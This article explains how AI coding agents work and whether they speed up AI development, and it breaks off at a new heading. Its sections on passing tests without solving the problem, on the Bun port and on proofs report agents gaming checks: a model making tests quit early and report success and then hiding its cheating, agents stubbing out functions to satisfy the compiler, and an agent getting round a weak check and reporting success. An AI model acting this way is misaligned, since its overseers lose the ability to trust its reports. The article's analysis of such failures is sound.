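# AI that builds software, and whether it speeds up the development of AI

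## What is being automated, and what is the feedback loop?

Automated software development is the use of AI systems to write, test, configure and repair computer programs. Machines have done parts of a programmer's work since the 1950s, but until recently people typed most of the code. At the companies that build the leading AI models, the models now write most of it. Building a model is largely software work, so AI that speeds up programming may also speed up the development of its successor. How fast AI advances will depend a good deal on how strong this effect is and whether it could become self-reinforcing.

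### Building an information system

The US standards agency NIST defines an *information system* in its glossary as a set of resources for collecting, processing, using, sharing and disposing of information. A hospital's appointment system, for example, includes the patient records, the servers and the network as well as the booking program. One of the definitions that NIST collects also includes the people who work with the system.

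The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, published the fourth version of its guide to software engineering in 2024. The guide's areas include requirements, design, construction, testing, operations, maintenance and configuration management, according to SFIA, a framework of professional skills.

Somebody first has to establish the requirements, such as whether two clinics may share a room or who may see a patient's history. Design then determines what the parts are and how they connect, for instance whether all clinics use one database and what happens when the network fails. Coding (the guide's "construction") turns the design into instructions in a programming language. Testers run the program on cases where they know the right answer, including awkward ones such as a booking in the hour when the clocks change. Configuration means setting the values that differ between installations,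 such as opening hours or the memory a server may use, and tracking which version runs where. Deployment puts the program on the machines that clerks and patients use. Maintenance is everything after that, including repairing faults, closing security holes and keeping up with changes in the law.

Few teams go through these stages once and in order. According to SEBoK's *An Overview of the SWEBOK Guide*, nearly every area of the current guide incorporates "agile" methods, in which a team shows the customer working software at short intervals and then repeats the stages. A ten-year-old program may have gone through coding and testing thousands of times.

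### From compilers to coding agents

The first programmers wrote the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. In the 1950s, compilers took over that step by translating a more readable language into those instructions, and people called this "automatic programming". The name did not last, because programmers went on to write more ambitious programs in the new languages.

The present wave rests on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Program code is text, so a model that has learned from enough of it can write it. A training run is the long computation that sets the numbers. Software feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, over and over, on thousands of specialised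 chips. Later stages of training also reward the model for completing tasks. A run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and counts the model's fix as a success if it passes the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them internally. It reports that SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, the benchmark can no longer show which of two good models is better.

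Code completion reached many programmers in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as they typed. From 2023 programmers also asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted in the answers. Coding agents followed in 2025. These are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can read files, edit code, run programs and act on the results. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Moving from chatbots to agents mattered because programmers no longer had to copy text back and forth and test each suggestion by hand.

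### Why AI development is largely software work

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Most of this work involves code. To test an idea, a researcher has to assemble the data and write and debug a program. Someone then has to spread a large experiment over many machines and watch it for signs of failure. The analysis consists partly of writing scripts that draw graphs and look for patterns across runs.

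*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) goes further and treats much of AI research as reducible to software engineering. Its examples are optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. That seems right for most of the hours researchers work, though perhaps not for the most valuable ones. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and when to abandon a line of work, and Anthropic concedes that its models lag well behind people at choosing goals.

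If that choice is what drives progress, automating the rest speeds it up less than you would expect from the hours it saves. Anthropic answers that conceptual breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that work. Anthropic is describing its own field and has an interest in the conclusion, and its argument does not settle how much of the progress came from the rare ideas. But the argument does make it hard to dismiss the routine work as unimportant.

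There are also reasons to expect automation to reach AI R&D before most other professions. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and that whoever automates AI R&D first gains an advantage over competitors.

### The loop

Suppose a company gives its researchers a better coding agent. An experiment that used to take a week to set up now takes an afternoon, so the researchers try more ideas. Some of the ideas work. One makes training cheaper, and another yields a more capable model from the same data. The company uses these improvements to build its next model, which is also a better coding agent. The researchers then use that agent for their next experiments, and the cycle repeats.

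Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Chip design has long had a similar loop, in which better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. But people kept doing most of the work that the tools did not cover. AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of the whole process, so that each advance speeds up more of the work that produces the next one.

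The feedback loop can also be faster for software than for hardware. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. Much of the literature therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

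The idea of this feedback loop predates AI that builds software. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had argued that a less capable machine would be enough to start the process. Once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

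The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't account for how quickly improvements would come. A machine might need fifty years to design a better successor, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case there would be a feedback loop but no explosion. Working out whether the gains outpace the growing difficulty takes growth mathematics and data, and Good had neither for this case. His 1966 version also starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything, while the current loop started with tools that beat people at some tasks and still needed them for the rest. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, would be the fully automated form of this loop.

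### Amdahl's law

While people still hold part of the work, their part limits the whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point about hardware. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against relying on many processors at once, because the steps of a program that must run one after another do not get any faster. Later writers turned the argument into a formula:

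speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose coding takes up half of a 40-hour week and an AI tool makes it ten times faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2 and the other 20 hours stay the same, so the week's work now takes 22 hours, a speedup of 40/22, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

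| Share of the work that speeds up (p) | Overall speedup if that part becomes 10× faster | Limit if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

The speedup depends heavily on p, the share of the work that is automated, and estimates of p vary with the job. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, writing code is only about 20% of a software developer's work, or somewhat more if debugging counts. At 20%, even writing perfect code instantly would make a developer only 1.25 times as fast.

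Work piles up where people still have to act. Another O'Reilly article, from 2026, lists bottlenecks in product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff produced far more code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

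Pistillo and colleagues infer from the law that as the automated share grows, each further step brings a bigger gain than the last. If automated work is done ten times faster, going from 50% to 60% automation raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2.2 times, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 5.3 to 10 times. Early gains are therefore small, but companies have a growing incentive to take people out of the last few steps.

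### Share of code, uplift and the speed of progress

Public claims about AI and programming tend to rest on one of three quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the uplift it gives (how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without), or the speed of AI progress. One can't be directly converted into another. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers are not necessarily ten times as productive, and even if they were, the company would not necessarily make progress ten times as fast.

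The share of code written by AI depends on what one counts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code at his company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the figure nearer 50% for code merged into the shared codebase, and nearer 90% if throwaway scripts are included. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, finds no standard way of tagging AI-written lines, so a rising share may reflect either more use of AI or a looser definition.

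Even if we knew exactly what share of code AI writes, we could not work out from it how much more productive AI makes engineers. Compilers have produced practically all machine instructions for decades, but that share doesn't measure how much they raised programmers' productivity. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for code they would not otherwise have written, and the share rises much faster than the value of the output. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive as they would be without it.

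Uplift can mean a gain in speed or a gain in the value of what someone produces, and the evaluation group METR (2026) asked people about each separately. A person who finishes a minor tool in a tenth of the usual time has gained a lot of speed but very little value. In another study, a METR researcher analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven colleagues and estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks in those transcripts. He treated this as a soft upper bound on their real uplift, which he thought was substantially lower.

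Kwa (2026), also a METR researcher but writing for himself, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old. In a standard economic model, output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

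That is above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when coding is half the work. Amdahl's law holds the mix of work fixed, so extra code is useless without a matching amount of everything else. In Kwa's model, researchers can change the mix, for instance by running a quick experiment where they would once have spent a day thinking about whether it was worth running. Kwa points out that if the mix were truly fixed, code output could only have doubled, not gone up eightfold.

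Part of the eightfold rise may still be padding. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Allowing for such problems, Kwa estimates an uplift of around 2.5. Other evidence suggests that the inputs are less interchangeable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) gives an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, of only 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. Kwa thinks a value below about 0.5 is implausible between coding and the rest of a researcher's work at Anthropic. These are different pairs of inputs, so both could be right, but Amdahl's limit is the safer guide where review is the constraint.

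The speed of AI progress depends on uplift and also on experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Twice as many ideas won't produce twice the results if researchers have no more compute to test them. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. In this calculation, eight times as much code makes research less than twice as fast, and each step rests on an assumption that someone could reasonably dispute.

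The conversion also fails in the other direction. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. By the same rule, that growth multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year, even if AI helps no one. Unusually fast progress in a given year may therefore come more from new chips than from coding agents.

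## How does a coding agent write software?

A language model can only produce text. It can't open a file or run a program, so a coding agent also needs a *harness*, ordinary software that carries out the model's written instructions. The harness adds the result of each action to the model's input, and the model then generates its next instruction. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) explains how this works in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Other harnesses differ in detail but follow the same cycle.

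### From bug report to merged change

Suppose a patient at a British hospital books an appointment in September for 9:00 on Monday 26 October, the day after the clocks go back. The appointment system sends her a reminder to come at 8:00. A clerk reports the error, and a programmer passes the report to a coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. According to Microsoft (2026), a typical prompt includes standing instructions, details of the programmer's machine, files that look relevant, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the request. Tools are the actions the harness will perform, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a command. To use one, the model writes a short message, in a fixed format, naming the tool and supplying the details.

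The model's first message contains a request to search for the code that sends reminders. The harness checks that the message is well formed, runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. Kasper calls each pass a round. Over the next few rounds the model reads the reminder code, which is correct, and then the booking code, which contains the bug. The system stores every appointment in universal time, but it converts the time using the clock offset on the day of *booking*. In September Britain is an hour ahead of universal time, so the system stored 9:00 as 8:00. By 26 October the offset was zero, so the reminder gave the time as 8:00.

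Having the agent write a plan before it edits anything helps, because every later step builds on its diagnosis of the problem. A programmer at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, recommends this in *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026), along with spelling out assumptions that a colleague would take for granted.

Next the agent writes a test that makes the same booking and checks for 9:00. The test fails, which supports the diagnosis. The agent changes the conversion to use the offset on the day of the appointment and runs all the tests. The new one passes, but an old test for weekly appointments now fails because it gets 10:00 instead of 9:00. The agent reads the code for weekly appointments and finds that an earlier programmer had noticed the missing hour and added it back. The corrected conversion makes that extra hour unnecessary, so the agent removes it,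 and all the tests pass.

The loop can end when the model replies without asking for a tool. The harness also limits the number of tool calls, lets the user cancel between rounds, and can run "stop hooks", which check the state of the work and may make the model continue.

The agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared codebase, where a colleague can read them line by line. The reviewer notices a problem that the tests don't cover. The fix works for new bookings, but several hundred appointments already in the database still have the wrong time. She asks for a script to correct them, the agent repeats the loop to write one, and she merges the result. The agent did nearly all the work, but without her review those patients would have arrived an hour early.

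### Working with limited context

The model retains nothing between rounds, so the harness has to supply the whole history each time. The most text a model can take in at once is its *context window*. Developers measure it in tokens, which are fragments of text that average somewhat less than an English word. By July 2026, Copilot users could choose models with windows of one million tokens, according to GitHub (2026). A window that size holds several long novels, but a program of half a million lines would need perhaps five million tokens.

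Resending the history also takes a lot of computation. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt holds 200,000, but by then the harness has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a software agent that runs on the user's own machine (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), deals with this by caching. It reuses the computation from the previous call and processes only what is new, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation (InfoQ, 2026). Caching works only if the earlier part of the prompt stays exactly the same. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order, which stopped the cache from working.

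When the conversation nears the limit, the harness *compacts* it by replacing earlier rounds with a summary. If the summary leaves out a failed fix, the agent may well try it again, so important information needs to be stored outside the conversation. GitHub (2026) reported in March that Copilot keeps the agent's plan through compaction and stores knowledge that its agents can share. Many teams also keep an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. For the hospital, it might explain how to run the tests and warn that the patient records are off limits. A long instruction file leaves less room in the window for the code.

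### Several agents at once

A main agent can also hand a task to a *subagent*, which has its own context window. The subagent might read forty files to find where the program sends text messages, then summarize what it found in one paragraph. The main agent gets the answer without filling its own window with those files.

Subagents can work in parallel, but two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's changes. The usual remedy is to give each agent a *worktree*, a separate working copy of the code. In VS Code, agents can start new sessions, read one another's recent conversations and send messages to steer the work, according to Help Net Security's *VS Code agent host runs Copilot, Claude, and Codex* (2026). The user has to confirm a message to another session, and the harness limits how many messages an agent can send in a burst.

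A second agent is also useful as a critic, especially if it runs on a different model. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a reviewer from OpenAI's GPT family that checks work by Anthropic's Claude. It does so after the plan, after a complex change, and after the agent has written tests but not yet run them. The idea is that a model tends to miss its own characteristic mistakes. In one trial, the reviewer caught a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which would have dropped three of four categories from search queries without raising an error. On long tasks spanning at least three files, though, the pair scored on average only 3.8% higher than the Claude model alone.

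### How models learn to do this

Learning to predict text gives a model a good idea of what code looks like but doesn't teach it to keep working through failures until a program runs. Developers teach this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. In programming, the score can come from a verifier, which is anything that checks a result automatically.

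Trainers can build a training task from a bug that people have already fixed and the tests they added to confirm the fix. They restore the code to its state before the fix, hide those tests and give the model the bug report. When the model finishes, a program runs the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a simple way of using such rewards in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

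score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training software then adjusts the model to make every step of the successful attempts slightly more likely and every step of the failed ones slightly less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. Trainers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

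The reward is also crude. An agent might spend twenty minutes reading the wrong file and still succeed, and that detour gets the same credit as the fix. Useful steps stand out only over a great many attempts, so the check has to take little enough time and computing power to run on all of them.

This favours programming over most other work. A test suite usually finishes in seconds or minutes, and thousands of copies can run at once. Public codebases also contain an enormous number of old bugs with known fixes. It would be harder to train a model to design a booking screen that clerks find easy to use. Clerks would have to try out every attempt, which is slow, and they would disagree with each other. The developers could train a second model to predict the clerks' ratings, but the first model would then learn to design screens with high predicted ratings, which aren't always the ones clerks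 find easy to use.

Some parts of programming are hard to check too. Tests measure whether code works on the cases they cover, but rarely whether the next programmer will understand it or whether the feature was worth adding. Agents are therefore probably better at writing code that works than at making it easy to understand or judging which features are worth adding. That fits the experience of the GitHub programmer, who found agents very good at well-scoped problems but in need of guidance on the complex ones that a company would give its senior engineers.

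### Passing the tests without solving the problem

The verifier rewards any code that passes the tests. The correct fix for the hospital's bug uses the clock offset on the day of the appointment, but an agent could instead add a line that returns 9:00 whenever the date is 26 October 2026. If the hidden test uses only that date, both versions get a reward of 1, and training reinforces whichever one the model produces. When the real bug is hard to fix and the trick is easy to find, more of the successful attempts will use the trick.

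OpenAI reported in March 2025 that this had happened in its own training. One model found a way to make the testing program quit early and report success, so many of the tests never ran. The researchers noticed because the model's written reasoning described the plan. When they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model often kept cheating without mentioning it.

Trainers can keep the tests where the model can't edit them, check many dates instead of one, and have another model read each change. These measures prevent the easy tricks, but every check has gaps, and a training run makes so many attempts that some are likely to exploit one. A high pass rate is strong evidence of a working program only if the tests are hard to pass without one.

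### The Bun port

In 2026 programmers began to use teams of agents on jobs that had been too expensive to consider. One was translating Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. The new language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days that May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so he is not a neutral source. But his account is unusually detailed and includes what went wrong.

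He began with a three-hour conversation with Claude about how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

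The full run went badly within two minutes because the agents shared one working copy. One agent set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another brought changes back, and then an agent ran a command to discard changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four worktrees with 16 agents each. At peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a work queue. Sumner had asked for the code to compile, and some agents gamed this check by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepts. Others left workarounds with long comments defending them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within hours. The agents may have been taking his request literally rather than repeating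 a habit from training.

The next check was Bun's test suite, which an empty function would not have passed. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against the new program. They made more than a million individual checks on each of three operating systems. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. By the time Sumner merged the port, every test passed on all six platforms. Nobody had deleted or skipped any, and he had confirmed that they were actually running.

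The AI bill came to about $165,000 at list prices. About 72 billion of the roughly 78 billion input tokens came from the cache. Without caching, the bill would have been far higher. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When he found a fault, he usually changed their instructions and let them redo the work. He also read a good deal of the code himself, but he couldn't have read all million new lines in that time.

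The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't, and the million checks missed all of them. Several came from lines of code that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. Both languages let a programmer state that something must be true at a certain point in the program. Zig always runs that statement, but the Rust version the agents chose is left out of the finished product. One such statement also updated a list, so a feature worked in testing builds and failed for users. Elsewhere, an agent had left in a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

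Sumner's team has fixed the 19 regressions, and by his count the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

### GitHub's rebuild

GitHub was more cautious when it migrated the Copilot runtime, the harness that runs its agents' sessions, tools and model calls. Agents moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is an account by the engineer who led the migration. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that the team wanted a runtime that other programs could embed directly.

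Sumner had replaced everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new halves. GitHub ported gradually and accepted the extra code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). During that time, the company put out 135 releases and colleagues kept adding features. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the new code throughout. For one component, Toub had 15 child sessions working on separate branches, each with its own worktree and agent loop, according to Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026).

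GitHub promoted the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the changes. But Jovanović notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. The AI cost about $120,000. Toub counted roughly three weeks of his own time, and thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

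That comparison and Sumner's figure of three engineers for a year are both guesses by the people who did the work, and neither project had a control group. Both men also say the rewrite would not have happened without agents. So the agents gave Bun a more stable program rather than saving it three engineer-years, and the value of that stability is harder to quantify.

### Building without an old program

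Both projects began with a working program, which matters more than their size. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as a specification. The old program already determines thousands of small details, such as what happens when a user enters an empty date. Anyone who doubts the new program's behavior can give both programs the same input and compare the results. Danjou ported a command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, over more than forty pull requests, so there was never much new code to compare at once.

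Agents can also write software from scratch. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in February 2026 that 16 Claude agents had written a compiler for the C language in about two weeks. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. The agents had no internet access and no manager. Each picked a task, left a note in a shared folder to claim it, and merged its work when done. Carlini built the harness and the tests.

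| Build | Size | Time | AI bill | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | $165,000 | One engineer, watching most of the time |
| Copilot runtime, from TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | About three weeks from the lead engineer, plus teammates' work and reviews |
| C compiler, from scratch | 100,000 lines of Rust | About 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher, building the harness and tests |

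The AI cost 15 to 20 cents per new line in all three cases. The compiler was "from scratch" only in the sense that the agents wrote all the code. C already had a published standard and large public test suites, and the agents also needed GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. When they reached the Linux kernel, they got stuck because they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them moving by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files their compiler had handled, and different agents could investigate different sets of files. The finished compiler produced slower code than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off, and towards the end of the project new features kept breaking old ones.

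This may not fully carry over to the large, old systems of banks and governments. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun port ran at about that pace, so the speed is possible, but Bun had a million automatic checks and an engineer who had written the original. Many old systems have neither. The old program still runs, but somebody has to find out which of its behaviours people depend on. For example, a hospital laboratory might rely on the appointment system exporting patients in a certain order, even though this is not documented or tested. Engineer's Codex says that agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

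An old program can also contain bugs. The agents at Bun copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and only Rust's stricter checks exposed it. Comparing the two programs' outputs would not have revealed the error, because the outputs were the same.

When a system is entirely new, there is nothing to compare it with. If the hospital wants patients to book by phone with an automated assistant, somebody must first decide what the assistant should do when a caller sounds confused. An agent can write both the code and the tests, but if it misunderstands the request, both may contain the same mistake and the tests will pass anyway. The team can write detailed requirements first, or build quickly, watch people use the result and correct it. Agents make the second option easier because discarding a version wastes little work, but watching people use the software still takes just as long.

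In AI R&D, an agent can check some of its work against an existing program. If it rewrites a training program to run faster, it can compare the new version's output and running time with the old one's. A new training method has no such reference, so researchers have to run the experiment to find out whether it is any good.

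## How does AI test, configure and repair systems?

Coding agents depend on tests to check their work, and they now write many of those tests. They also choose settings for the machines that run the code and look for the cause when a live system fails. How well they do each job depends a good deal on how easily they can tell whether they have succeeded.

### Writing tests that catch mistakes

To write a test, a model reads the code and any existing tests, then proposes a new input and the result the code should give. Ordinary software runs the new test and discards it if it doesn't compile or if its outcome varies from run to run.

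It is harder to tell whether the test is useful. Many teams measure *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. This identifies lines that were never tested, but a line can run without anything checking what it did. A model that optimizes only for coverage can therefore reach 100% with tests that call every function but never check the results.

Mutation testing is a more demanding way to check a program's tests. A tool makes a copy of the program with a small fault in it, called a mutant, and runs the tests on that copy. If the tests all pass, they would also have missed a real mistake of that kind.

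Suppose the hospital lets patients cancel online up to 24 hours before an appointment. The rule is one line of code:

can_cancel = (hours_left >= 24)

Two tests, one at 48 hours and one at 2 hours, already give full coverage. Now the tool changes ">=" to ">".

| Hours left | Original | Mutant | Does the test catch the mutant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 24 | Yes | No | Yes |

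Only a test at exactly 24 hours catches the fault, and that test adds no coverage. Some mutants are impossible to catch because they behave the same as the original program. For example, if the system counts whole hours, changing ">= 24" to "> 23" has no effect. No general procedure can identify every such mutant.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model for each step. Given an earlier privacy bug, the model plants a similar one in a piece of code. It then judges whether the change affects what the code does, and writes a test that fails on the altered code and passes on the original. In late 2024 the team ran the system on 10,795 pieces of code from Meta's apps. The existing tests missed 9,095 of the planted faults. The model judged that 4,660 of those changed what the code does, and the system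 produced 571 tests that caught planted faults. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that aimed for coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at two trial events accepted 73% of the tests, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The system used Llama 3.1, which is far behind current models, so a newer model would probably produce more.

The system keeps a test only if it passes on the current code, so it treats whatever the program does now as correct. Such tests guard against future mistakes but can't reveal existing ones. A test written this way before the agent fixed the hospital's reminder bug would have expected the 8:00 reminder and failed once the time was corrected. To recognize the bug, somebody has to know that the patient booked 9:00.

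### Fuzzing

Testers can find some bugs without knowing the right output for each input, by looking for errors that no input should cause in any program. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code. Other software checks for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored block, which attackers can often exploit.

A fuzzer produces raw bytes, however, and programs that use a software library must call its functions in a particular order. A *fuzz harness* (unrelated to the harness that runs a coding agent) makes those calls, using the bytes as input. For an image library, it might create a decoder, pass it the bytes as if they were a picture, and then release the memory. If the harness releases the memory too early, the program crashes even though the library is fine.

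*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms have reached 94% in earlier work on automatically generated harnesses. The team wrote to the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about AI-written harnesses. More than half never replied, and those who did worried mainly about false reports.

In the team's own system, an agent studies how programs should call a library, writes a harness, and then tests that harness with inputs designed to expose its mistakes. The team sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. The stated false-alarm rate of 4.8% includes the 11 undecided reports in the total. Without them the rate is 6.5%, which is still very low. The system also checked 586 harnesses already in use, and maintainers confirmed 45 of the faults it found. Repairing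 those harnesses exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for over 25 years.

Other systems have had more trouble. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) also reports real bugs that developers have since fixed, but the system's false alarms came from harnesses built on wrong assumptions about how a library works, including which program is responsible for a given piece of memory.

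### Proving code correct

Unlike a fuzzer, which finds only the errors it happens to trigger, a proof covers every possible input. Someone first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code must do. The agent then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. Because the checker rejects a faulty proof, nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

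*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole codebases, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. For example, in a small banking program, agents had to prove that creating an account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of zero, for every possible account and ledger. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 codebases, and ten were not completed by any agent.

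Agents do better at verifying short programs than large codebases. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of 782 short programs. In a large codebase, the proof for one function relies on facts about many others. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first proving the shared results they needed.

When a program is checked by proof, the specification has to define the right output. The banking rule on its own would also hold for a program that emptied everyone else's account whenever it opened a new one. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote several overlapping specifications for each function. They also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed.

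*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved correct, but some defects survived the proofs. One encoder worked for only one of its parameter sets. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Proofs are therefore most useful where people can say exactly what the software should do, as they often can in encryption.

### Automated code review

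A model can also look for mistakes by reading the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The company ran the reviewer on its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Anthropic's engineers and tests had missed those bugs.

But Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises a false alarm. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious bug, and the reviewer flags a third of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 3,000 changes, it would flag 10 real bugs and about 150 harmless changes. Engineers dismissing 15 false warnings for every real one might well stop reading them. An analysis of old code also can't show whether anyone would have acted on a warning at the time.

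### Choosing the settings

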